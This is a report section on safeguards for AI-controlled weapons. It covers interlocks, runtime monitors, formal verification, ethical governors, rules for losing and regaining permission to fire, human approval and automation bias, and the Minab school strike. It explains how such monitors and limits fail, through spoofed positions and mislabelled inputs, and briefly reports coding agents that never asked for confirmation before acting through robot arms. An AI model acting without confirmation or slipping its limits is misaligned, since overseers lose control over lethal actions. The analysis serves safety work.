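Multiplying the two failure rates works only for a limit that both safeguards can check. Suppose the model mistakes an ambulance for an army lorry inside the permitted square, with 20 minutes left and a valid approval. The interlock works correctly and still allows the strike, because all its conditions are met and none of them concerns ambulances. For a ban on attacking ambulances, the rate of wrong attacks is therefore the model's own error rate of one in 100, however good the interlock is.

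A hardware interlock can enforce limits on time, place, arming and the number of shots, and can require that an authorisation is present, but it cannot tell a tank from an ambulance. That takes an image recogniser, which is a statistical model with too many possible inputs to test. Engineers have built chips that classify military vehicles in drone video, but moving a recogniser onto a chip may make it faster without giving it the simplicity that justified the interlock.

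Arming and the 30-minute window are the loitering munition's limits that best suit hardware. A limit on shots hardly matters for a munition that destroys itself in one strike. On a gun turret, a counter that allowed only a few rounds per approval could keep a mistaken identification from causing a long series of attacks.

An approval lock can verify that a valid code arrived, but not that the sender looked at the image or that the image was labelled correctly. A location limit is a weaker case, because false satellite signals can corrupt the position reading, as Feng and colleagues note. An enemy who can send such signals may be able to defeat the limit at will, and the interlock's failure rate on a test bench is then of very little use in predicting how often it will fail in the field.

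That leaves only software and whoever supervises it to enforce the order to attack only military vehicles, and none carrying wounded people. Tighter limits on time and place can still reduce the chances for error. If the munitions met five protected vehicles instead of 50, a violation rate of 2.1 per cent would give about 0.1 wrong clearances on average instead of about one.

### Proposals for AI-controlled machines

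Several 2026 papers propose a safety layer between an AI model and the machine it controls. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes one for groups of autonomous machines, with drone swarms as the main example. AI software would interpret the scene and the mission, then send a short message to a programmable chip. The message might contain a topic, the sender's identity, a confidence level, a time stamp and an expiry time. The chip would release an action only if the message was still valid, enough participants agreed and any required human approval had arrived. Below the chip, simpler circuits near the motors would limit thrust and movement.

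The chip would apply its rules to messages that software had already interpreted, so it would not judge meaning itself, despite the word "semantic" in the title. If the software labelled an ambulance as an army lorry with high confidence, the message could satisfy every rule. The chip is reprogrammable, which the three researchers count as an advantage because missions change. But this also weakens it as a safeguard, since anyone able to load a new configuration could alter the limit.

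Borghoff and colleagues argue that such systems fail mainly from poor coordination between their parts, and less from poor reasoning. The Gettysburg accident, with its failed data link and late change of plan, fits that view, but misidentification mattered at least as much there and in the Patriot shootdowns. The paper presents no measurements and no complete prototype, but there is an open-source software version of the coordination rules.

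The same team's *Guarded Swarms* (2026) supplied the idea of a lower layer, in which fast analogue circuits can veto a motor command even when communications fail or an attacker controls the software. However, if a circuit makes one drone abandon its task, the others continue with theirs. Borghoff and colleagues leave it to future work to have the veto trigger a reassessment by the whole swarm, which would matter if the drone had stopped because of an error that all the drones shared.

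Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, divide the safety checks differently. One set of monitors would assess the robot's perception, plans and movements. A "decision gate" would reject plans inappropriate in context, and an "action gate" would block or correct physically unsafe movements. They consider both gates necessary because a filter on movement cannot recognise that handing over a knife is dangerous in a particular situation, while a model that can recognise this may be too slow to prevent a collision.

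The paper's most useful idea is to convert a judgement about meaning into something a simpler layer can measure. In its example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. The monitor recognises the danger and raises the minimum distance the action gate enforces from 0.3 metres to 1 metre, so the robot can go around the child and put the pan down safely. A munition's software could in principle mark a forbidden zone around an ambulance, and a simple device would then enforce that zone through the final dive. This would protect the ambulance from a later error in planning or steering, but only if the model had already recognised the ambulance.

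Kim and colleagues argue from examples and do not report a working system. They also concede that a gate that is itself a large AI model may have learned from the same data as the model it checks and may make the same mistakes. The software gates that Zhu and colleagues tested on robots are better evidence that the general approach can reduce harm, though they shared this weakness and had no hardware of their own.

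Other engineers would keep the safety layer in software. *Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes* (2026) adopts a "Physical AI Harness", a program that continuously supervises an AI model's decisions and keeps them within limits set by the robot's physical abilities and the needs of its surroundings. Such a program can apply more detailed rules than a switch, but it depends on the computer that runs it.

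## How far can software alone hold a weapon to its limits?

Software already prevents fatal accidents on a military aircraft. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the jet lost more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, told the student three times to recover. At the third call, a program on the F-16 rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the case to introduce runtime monitors, which are the best argument for keeping a weapon's limits in software.

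### How a runtime monitor works

Like most runtime monitors, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) splits control of the machine into three parts.

1. A complex controller does the job. On the F-16 this is the pilot, and on the loitering munition it would be the AI software. Nobody has to prove that this controller is safe.
2. A simple backup controller can carry out only a few manoeuvres, which engineers can check thoroughly. The F-16's backup rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.
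3. A switching rule decides which of the two is in control. Auto GCAS compares the jet's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain and takes over when a crash is imminent, as Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, explains.

The switching rule has to act before the machine breaks the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but no driver could stop it in time. It can stop in time only while *v*² is no more than 2*ad*, where *v* is its speed, *d* is its distance from the wall and *a* is its maximum deceleration, so the monitor must brake before *v*² exceeds 2*ad*.

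The loitering munition can't stop in mid-air, so it has to turn to stay inside its square. Suppose it flies at 40 metres per second and can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared. Its tightest turn then has a radius of *v*²/*a*, or 320 metres. If it is heading straight for the edge, the monitor must start the turn at least 320 metres inside, with an extra margin for wind and position error. The backup controller could then hold the munition in a circle, which is a safe state for a fixed-wing aircraft until its battery or fuel runs low. In the final dive, the munition cannot pull out below a certain height, so the monitor must make its last check before the munition reaches it.

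A monitor of this kind does not depend on how the complex controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not verify the monitor again when the complex controller changes, so an armed force could load a new AI model every month and keep the same proven monitor. They also warn that monitors add cost, parts that can fail and places to attack. They would use a simple controller without a monitor if it could do the whole job.

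### What the F-16 record proves

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. The totals probably differ because they were compiled at different times, though none has a clear date. The Air Force is still upgrading the F-16 version, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

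The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths caused by pilots flying into the ground, which account for three-quarters of F-16 fatalities. But the laboratory helped to develop the system, and a count of saves leaves out any occasions when it acted needlessly or too late. The individual cases are more convincing. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness over a Nevada range, where the software took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both came round during the pull-up and helped to complete the recovery, but would very likely have died without the software.

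The laboratory also describes Auto GCAS as "a software update", so the system's record is evidence that software can enforce a limit on a dangerous machine without a separate physical device.

But the ground is easy to avoid. It stays where the map shows it, and nobody disguises it. Height is measurable, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. The pilot can also override the system if it is wrong, as Defence Blog notes, but nobody can override a munition that has no radio link.

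Most research on monitors has dealt with similar physical limits, such as avoiding collisions or staying on the road. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends the idea to whole missions. Its monitor checks whether a high-level command would still let a vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. A munition's monitor could similarly check a plan before the munition followed it and reject any that crossed a forbidden area, but someone would still have to mark that area on a map.

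### Rockets that decide to destroy themselves

Engineers let software fire explosives on space rockets. For decades, a safety officer on the ground tracked each American rocket and could send a radio command to destroy it if it strayed towards people. In February 2017 a SpaceX Falcon 9 became the first rocket launched from Florida's Eastern Range to rely mainly on an autonomous system for this.

Safety staff load the rules before launch, including boundaries the rocket must not cross. During flight, an onboard unit checks the rocket's position and speed against the rules, using satellite and inertial sensors. If the rocket breaks a rule, the unit issues the destruct command itself. It needs no command link from the ground, so it can still act when the radio fails, and it does not have to wait for a person to react.

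This is probably the closest civil precedent for software that keeps a dangerous flying machine within a set area. People made the difficult judgements in advance when they decided where debris could fall, so the program only has to compare numbers. The designers also know which error is worse, because destroying a healthy rocket wastes money, while failing to destroy a stray one could kill people. A munition can similarly err on the side of safety by not striking.

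Software needs a physical device to carry out its commands. On the first full flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the autonomous system triggered the destruct charges, but the rocket took much longer than expected to break up.

### Proving that a program obeys its rules

A monitor can contain its own programming errors, and tests may miss one that appears as rarely as the Therac-25's skipped turntable check. Formal verification avoids this problem by proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers.

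The best known example of formally verified software is seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers in Australia first verified in 2009. A kernel is the innermost program on a computer and controls which other programs can use its memory and devices. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That rate, about 435 lines of code per person-year, is far too slow for most software but might be tolerable for a short program that controls whether a warhead can arm.

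A verified kernel can separate programs that share a computer. If the munition's AI model and its monitor run in different compartments, a fault or an intruder in the model's compartment cannot change the monitor's memory. This answers part of the argument for separate hardware, which was that the main program should not be able to interfere with the safeguard.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested the idea in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme. Engineers rebuilt important parts of the software on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a crew, and used seL4 to keep those parts apart from less trusted programs. In 2015 a team of professional attackers had six weeks to try to take control. They started with access to one part of the computer system, which few real enemies would have, but failed to break out of that part or disrupt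 the helicopter's operation.

That result is impressive and much better evidence than a manufacturer's assurance, but it concerns intruders in the software. False satellite signals or a valid but mistaken order can still misdirect a helicopter whose programs are perfectly separated. The proof of seL4 also assumes that the processor works as its makers describe.

### Proofs written by AI

Such proofs have become much quicker to produce. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem, a formal methods specialist, announced that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this as a way to verify projects for which years of expert effort had been impractical. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239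 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks, and Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reports that it produced 180 million lines of proof.

Nobody has to read all 180 million lines, because a small program called a proof checker examines every step and rejects the proof if any is invalid. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs an unusually good job for language models, because a made-up step only means the model has to try again. People still have to read the specification and trust the checker.

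The specification in this project was fairly modest. The team took 239 existing test programs for the libraries and proved that each would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a particular type of processor, a model of the Linux operating system and a fixed amount of memory. EconoTimes points out that the proofs do not rule out other bugs, and Claude could not complete a proof for some targets.

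So the comparison slightly understates seL4's proof, which shows that the kernel meets its specification as well as that it doesn't crash. A munition's program could run without crashing and still confine the munition to the wrong square. Even so, if an AI model can produce proofs on this scale in weeks, cost is no longer a good excuse for leaving a weapon's monitor unverified, since the monitor would be tiny compared with many of these libraries.

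Someone still has to specify what the monitor should do. Hobbs and colleagues quote a description of specification as "difficult, unglamorous, and arguably the biggest bottleneck". The time limit takes one line to specify, but the laws of war are much harder.

### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the classic attempt to put those laws into code, in research for the US Army and in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. His "ethical governor", named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed, would sit between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out.

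The governor holds two kinds of rule. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, for example a ban on attacking a cultural site. Obligations come from the mission, such as an order to attack a particular kind of enemy force. An attack must break no prohibition and be required by at least one obligation. The governor then estimates the harm to civilians for the available weapons and aiming points, looks for a choice that does less damage, and refuses if the expected harm is too great relative to the target's military importance.

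Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated a prototype in simulation. In one scenario, based on a real decision by American forces in Afghanistan, an uncrewed aircraft finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. They are a legitimate target, but the cemetery is protected, so the governor withholds permission to fire.

Arkin argued that such a machine might eventually behave better than soldiers do, not that it would be perfect. A robot has no fear or desire for revenge, and it can wait to be fired on because it doesn't need to protect itself. He cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. His point is serious because a limit in software has to be compared with how people actually behave in war.

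However, the prototype received the identity of the people in the cemetery and the cemetery's location as data. Arkin acknowledged that reliable recognition of combatants, people surrendering and the wounded had yet to be developed. Critics such as the computer scientist Noel Sharkey doubted that sensors could provide it, or that a program could weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. The two have no common unit, and although a programmer can assign numbers to both, the law does not specify them.

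In this report's terms, the ethical governor is a runtime monitor with semantic safety constraints. The vision-language models of 2026 could supply some of the recognition that Arkin's prototype lacked. The safety gates of Zhu and colleagues do roughly this for a robot arm. But the governor would apply its rules in the same way whether or not the model had recognised the scene correctly.

### What a proof leaves out

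The gap is easy to see if the loitering munition's limits are written as a specification:

*The program may send the firing command only if time ≤ 30 minutes, position is inside the square, label = "military vehicle" and wounded = "no".*

Engineers could prove that the program never breaks this rule. But the rule refers to four values in the computer's memory, the first two supplied by instruments and the others by the AI model. If the model mislabelled an ambulance, a verified program would therefore allow the attack, just as an interlock would, and the proof would still be correct.

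Today's methods for verifying the model itself would not close the gap. Researchers can prove some narrow properties of a neural network, for instance that a slight change in brightness will not change how it classifies a particular picture. To prove that it recognises ambulances, they would first need an exact definition of an ambulance in terms of pixels, and developers use neural networks for this task because they lack such a definition.

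A monitor could instead check the model's confidence score and block any strike for which it is below 95 per cent. That rule is easy to enforce, but it would still allow mistaken strikes when the score is high.

Software is more promising for protecting fixed places. A munition could carry the coordinates of thousands of hospitals, schools and camps, and a verified monitor could keep it away from all of them. No mechanical interlock could hold such a list, so software enforces this limit better. The list has to be correct and current, and it can't protect moving vehicles such as ambulances.

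### Losing and regaining permission to fire

Evidence about a target will always be imperfect, so software also needs a rule for what to do when that evidence gets worse. In an August 2026 commentary for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposed that a weapon should lose permissions immediately when the evidence for them degrades, and regain them only slowly.

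His example is also a loitering munition. Its radio link drops, its satellite position becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys degrade its sensor data. The software correctly narrows its permission state, so the munition may search and track but not strike. Then a clean position reading arrives, a vehicle's track holds steady for a few seconds, and the link returns intermittently. If the software restores permission as soon as each reading crosses its threshold, the munition is immediately allowed to strike, even though few of its inputs were reliable moments earlier.

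Suppose that, during interference, each position reading has a one in ten chance of looking clean. Over 30 readings, a rule that restores permission after one clean reading has about a 96 per cent chance of restoring it while the interference continues. Requiring ten clean readings in a row reduces that chance to about two in a billion.

An enemy who sends false signals could produce ten convincing readings as easily as one, so persistence isn't enough against deception. Oktenli would also require independent corroboration, new input from an operator, or some combination, depending on the mission. For the munition, the software might compare the satellite position with landmarks in the camera image, which a false satellite signal does not alter.

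Engineers already give ordinary machines separate thresholds for switching on and off. A thermostat set to 20 degrees may start the heating at 19 and stop it at 21, so that the boiler doesn't switch constantly. Without a gap like this, a weapon near its threshold could flip rapidly between being allowed and forbidden to strike, and an enemy could use brief bursts of interference to influence when it fires. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar choice for runtime monitors. A "latched" monitor keeps the backup in control until a stated release condition is met, while an "unlatched" one hands control back as soon as the machine is within its safe limits. Oktenli's rule would latch the loss of permission, so a weapon that lost permission to strike would not regain it until a release condition was met.

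Under the proposal, designers first list the evidence that each action requires. Navigating may need less evidence than tracking, and tracking less than striking. Designers then write separate rules for losing and regaining each permission, and tie each permission to the particular evidence that justified it. Finally, testers attack the rules for regaining permissions and record what the weapon was allowed to do at every moment.

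The third part matters a good deal for the ambulance. Suppose an operator approves a strike on an army lorry, and smoke then hides the road for 20 seconds. When the smoke clears, the software finds a vehicle near the expected place and resumes tracking, but this may be an ambulance that was driving behind the lorry. Under Oktenli's rule, the earlier approval would lapse with the old track, and the munition would need a new approval. A steady track shows only that the software is following the same patch of the image from frame to frame, and that patch may contain the wrong vehicle.

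A munition that waits for better evidence can miss chances to strike. If interference occurs once a minute and recovery takes 30 seconds, the munition is allowed to strike for at most half of its flight, and more frequent interference could stop it from striking at all. Oktenli replies that a munition could keep permission to navigate, track or return while it waits, and that giving it full authority on bad evidence "simply converts uncertainty into permission". Oktenli is right about safety, but the missed strikes still matter just as much to a commander.

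Oktenli offers no experiment or working system, and leaves each programme to set its own thresholds. The idea is still unusually practical, because a small program that engineers can verify can keep the record and apply the rules. It would improve a weapon with any kind of AI model. However, the program cannot detect an error that leaves all the evidence looking good.

### What the Pentagon tests

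Proofs do not cover the AI model itself, so confidence in it has to come from tests. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to test AI-enabled and autonomous systems in realistic conditions before and after the armed forces adopt them.

Several of its requirements address weaknesses that appeared in the robot experiments. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, with both familiar and unfamiliar examples. They must test the model as part of the complete system, and consider what changes when engineers compress the model to run on different equipment, as they might for a small drone. Tests must include attempts to deceive the model or corrupt its data. Testing continues after the system enters service, and testers must support ways to disengage it or return it to an earlier version if it performs badly.

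Oktenli notes that the manual does not explicitly require testers to record the permission state over time. A more basic gap is that the manual, as issued in December 2024, does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, though an update is planned for when test procedures for them mature. It covers a narrow image recogniser but probably not a model that reads a commander's written order and plans an attack, even though that kind of model is the hardest to predict.

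The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier stages of testing. It recommends runtime monitors, formal verification and the isolation of critical code, so the methods in this section are already part of official advice, though that advice is not binding. The guidebook also warns that requirements for autonomous systems are often "untestable, or poorly defined" and that the performance of black-box AI is unknown in untested situations.

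### Is software against hardware the right comparison?

Auto GCAS and the Therac-25's turntable check were both software on the machine they were meant to protect. Auto GCAS has saved at least 11 aircraft, while the Therac-25's check let a fatal beam through. This is partly because Auto GCAS guards against pilot failure, and its computer keeps working when the pilot blacks out. The Therac-25's check was part of the same program that controlled the treatment, so one programming error could disable the check while the machine kept running.

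A weapon's AI model and its monitor would both be software, so designers would have to create the independence that the F-16 gets from having a human pilot. A verified kernel can keep the two programs apart on one computer, but it cannot give them separate power supplies or cameras. Rocket designers normally go further and put the destruct logic in a separate unit with redundant sensors. That unit runs software but has most of the qualities engineers value in an interlock.

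For limits on time, place and approval, whether a safeguard is simple enough to verify and has its own sources of information matters more than whether its logic is in code or circuits. Hardware does not guarantee these qualities, since a chip may be reprogrammable, like the one Borghoff and colleagues propose, or may share a sensor with the main computer.

The US Army's fuze reviewers are stricter and assume in their calculations that software will fail. This assumption is sensible for ordinary code but will be harder to justify for a few hundred lines with a complete proof of correctness. Even a perfect program, though, can't stop a damaged processor from sending the wrong signal.

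Hardware still has two advantages over software. A program can withhold a firing signal, but only a physical break in the circuit ensures that a dead or faulty computer cannot supply the energy to fire. Hardware is also much harder to change. A single software update can correct a hospital's coordinates on 200,000 drones or delete the whole list of protected sites, but somebody has to open each drone to remove a physical part.

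A sensible design would therefore combine software with a hardware interlock. A small verified program would apply the detailed rules about time, place and approval, and its permission would be one of the conditions for closing a physical break in the firing circuit. If the program crashed or lost power, the circuit would stay open.

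## Does requiring a human to authorise an attack restrain the weapon?

An approval lock can make a weapon wait for a person's decision. Whether that restrains the weapon depends on how good the decision is.

People use "human control" for three different arrangements, which ask different things of the person.

| Form of control | When the person decides | What the person has to know | How it commonly fails |
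|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each engagement | Just before the strike | What this target is and what is near it | A wrong label, or too little time |
| Setting bounds for the mission | Before launch | What will be in the area, and how often the weapon misidentifies it | The scene changes after launch |
| Being able to stop an attack | During the attack | That something has gone wrong | A lost link, or a late warning |

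A weapon can combine bounds, human approval and a human veto. The loitering munition is bounded by its square and its half-hour limit, and while the radio works an operator may also approve a strike or call one off. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had no antenna, so nobody could approve a strike or call one off once it was in the air.

Most of the public argument is about whether a person should approve each attack. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* fairly calls that argument "overwhelmingly normative rather than empirical", since far less has been written on how well people do it.

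### When is an approval a judgement?

Suppose the munition sends its operator a picture of a vehicle with the label "army lorry". To judge the target, the operator has to see enough of the vehicle to check the label, and to know when the camera took the picture and who else is nearby. It also helps to know how often the software gets such labels wrong in that light and at that distance. With none of this information, the operator can only confirm that the software applied the label. The operator must also be free to refuse, and a refusal shouldn't need more explanation than an approval.

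The time an operator needs to review an attack request depends on the target. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to study the picture and compare it with the order. A single munition can circle while the operator decides. But if several munitions each send one request a minute, the operator can properly review requests from only three. With six, the operator must either spend only ten seconds on each request or let requests pile up. This is already a practical matter in Ukraine, where one operator can manage several ground robots at once, according to The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine*.

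Planned air strikes are different, because commanders choose the pace. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). One reviewer working without a break would have had 86 seconds per target. Giving each target half an hour would have required about 21 reviewers on duty at all times, or fewer if they had started before the war. That is few people for a campaign of that size, so any shortage of review time was at least partly a staffing decision.

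### Do operators accept a machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. An operator with this bias may approve a target because the software proposed it, even if the picture shows something else.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report what they call the first direct experimental evidence on this bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, had to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds, each cadet did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, the cadet then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers randomised whether the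 recommendation was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

The main analysis covers the five easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), and civilians did so 18.2 per cent of the time (15.0 to 21.3). Both figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice score, and background and trust in AI.

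That is encouraging, but the measure counts only people who gave up a right answer for a wrong one. It leaves out those who misidentified the aircraft themselves and then found that the AI agreed. During practice, with no time limit and nothing hidden, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. If they did about as well in the easier rounds, about 23 per cent would have started with the wrong answer and another 8 per cent would have switched to it. They would therefore have ended up wrong in about three of every ten cases where the AI was wrong.

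An operator with that record would catch about two-thirds of a weapon's misidentifications. For the munitions that examine 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them protected, a violation rate of 2.1 per cent produced an average of about one wrong clearance. This operator would reduce that to about a third. The figure is only a rough guide, since telling aircraft apart by their tails differs from finding a red cross in a grainy video. But it suggests that human approval is a useful safeguard, though much weaker than a fuze.

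Some features of the experiment probably improved the cadets' results. They were volunteers, 45 per cent of those invited, with nothing at stake except a little course credit. More importantly, they had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. A weapon's operator usually sees the software's label along with the picture, or sees only the label, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. A designer could copy the experiment by hiding the label until the operator has entered an identification. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that such independent checks are among the best remedies for automation bias.

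The comparison with civilians is weaker than it appears, because many of them may not have understood the task. They correctly identified only 52 per cent of the practice aircraft, about what guessing would give. However, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, so misunderstanding the task may not explain the gap.

Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers told them that the adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but in this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so the cadets were responding to an uninformative assurance. Soldiers in the field will usually have little more than a similar assurance by which to judge an adviser.

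People can also reject a machine's advice when it is right. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, and the crew overrode it under extreme stress. They report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These figures are hard to interpret because, judging by the number of trials, they seem to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it, which does not show aversion to AI.

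A more accurate recogniser can make its human supervisor more likely to miss its mistakes. An earlier review, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Designers therefore can't estimate how often both model and operator will fail by multiplying the model's error rate by an operator error rate measured with a poorer model. An operator who catches two-thirds of a less reliable system's mistakes may catch a much smaller share from a system that has been right 500 times in a row.

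### The Washington hearing

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses worried about both weapons that select their own targets and software that recommends targets to people. The software concerned them because it can shape a decision while leaving the person formally responsible.

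Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation and intervene in time. AI in Ukraine had cut some decisions from hours to minutes, she said, and the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system.

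Her three conditions are a good test of any approval procedure, but the hearing did not show how often real procedures fail it. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, all from advocacy groups, research institutes or a university, and none from the Pentagon or a company that makes such software.

The commission also accepted into its record a 2024 article about Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza. According to early reports, people had only seconds to approve each of its targets. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong, and say that Israeli commanders had set in advance the level of confidence they would accept. If so, the most important judgement was the choice of that threshold, which would have affected every later approval.

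### What role did AI play in Minab?

The leading example in this debate is now the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran, on the first day of the war. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

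The United States very probably carried out the strike. An unnamed American official said that a preliminary military assessment had found it at fault, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026). ProPublica notes that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, striking next to the school. But the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

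Most accounts also agree that the intelligence was out of date. Military planners believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, sources told KEYT, a Californian television station. Satellite images showed that the site had since gained walls and a separate entrance, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Reviewers who had only the old information and did not compare old images with new ones would have had little reason to doubt the target.

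American forces used the Maven Smart System in the opening strikes. Maven is software from the company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps staff prepare targets. Whether it contributed to this error is disputed.

- Semafor's sources blame people and not AI.
- Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was one cause, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter, summarises the investigation under a headline that goes further than its own text.
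- Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, and it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.
- Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to recheck the intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency", as The New Arab reports.
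- There was speculation that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had a part in the strike. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reports that US forces used Claude on the first day of the war, but gives no evidence that it had anything to do with the school.

Both accounts of the warnings could be true. A program may warn that a file is old without detecting that it contradicts a newer picture, and the warnings may have appeared in a different program from the one staff were relying on. The Pentagon's report might settle this. Central Command declined to comment in March when asked whether AI had a role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

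People planned the attack on the school, and requiring their approval did not prevent it because they relied on an outdated description of the site. None of these accounts suggests that an autonomous weapon system chose the school or that an image recogniser mistook it for a base. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, quoted in Small Wars Journal, wrote that some people had failed to update a database and others had "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". This is the most convincing short explanation, but it omits staff cuts. According to Erfan's summary, Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site.

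Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). An AI that rereads the same database may repeat the same mistake. Some targeting experts would rather have software compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person, as The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports. This check would be more independent, and apparently simple, since information about the school was public.

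### A message or a physical condition?

The operator's approval also has to reach an armed drone in a form that the drone cannot misinterpret. If it arrives as ordinary language, the AI model has to interpret it, which makes the approval another semantic safety constraint. An operator who writes "looks good, carry on" may mean that the munition should keep following the lorry, but the model may interpret it as permission to strike. Telling the model to ask first is no more reliable. In Sun and Zhang's tests of coding agents with robot arms, no model stopped to ask for confirmation.

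A fixed yes-or-no message that ordinary code reads removes the ambiguity. But the message is a value in a computer's memory, and a programming error or a mistaken command can change it. The drone boat in California left its safe mode because of a message sent by accident.

The alternative is to make the approval a physical condition for arming, using a code lock separate from the AI model, like the permissive action link on a nuclear weapon. The warhead then stays unarmed until the lock receives a valid code, even if the model misunderstands the operator's words.

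A physical lock makes the approval much harder to bypass, but it does not improve the judgment behind it. A lock would not have saved the school in Minab, because the people with the authority to open it believed they were attacking a naval base.

### What should an approval cover?

If a lock stays open after a human approves one attack, that approval also permits whatever the munition does next. Each approval should therefore be for one specified target and, as in Oktenli's proposal, expire if the software loses track of that target.

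The approval should also expire quickly. A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 800 metres in a minute, so a lorry that was alone in a field may soon be beside a crowded market. Even if it stays put, soldiers may load wounded people into it. A short expiry time also prevents anyone from reusing an old approval, by accident or on purpose.

The third tie is between the approval and the evidence the operator saw. When the operator approves, the console can attach a short code calculated from the picture and the information on the screen, so that a different picture would give a different code. If the software later changes its label or replaces the track, the approval no longer matches and the munition needs a new one. The new request should show what has changed, or the operator may approve it out of habit.

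The lock on the munition can check only that the software still reports following the approved lorry, so the expiry time matters even if the track looks steady.

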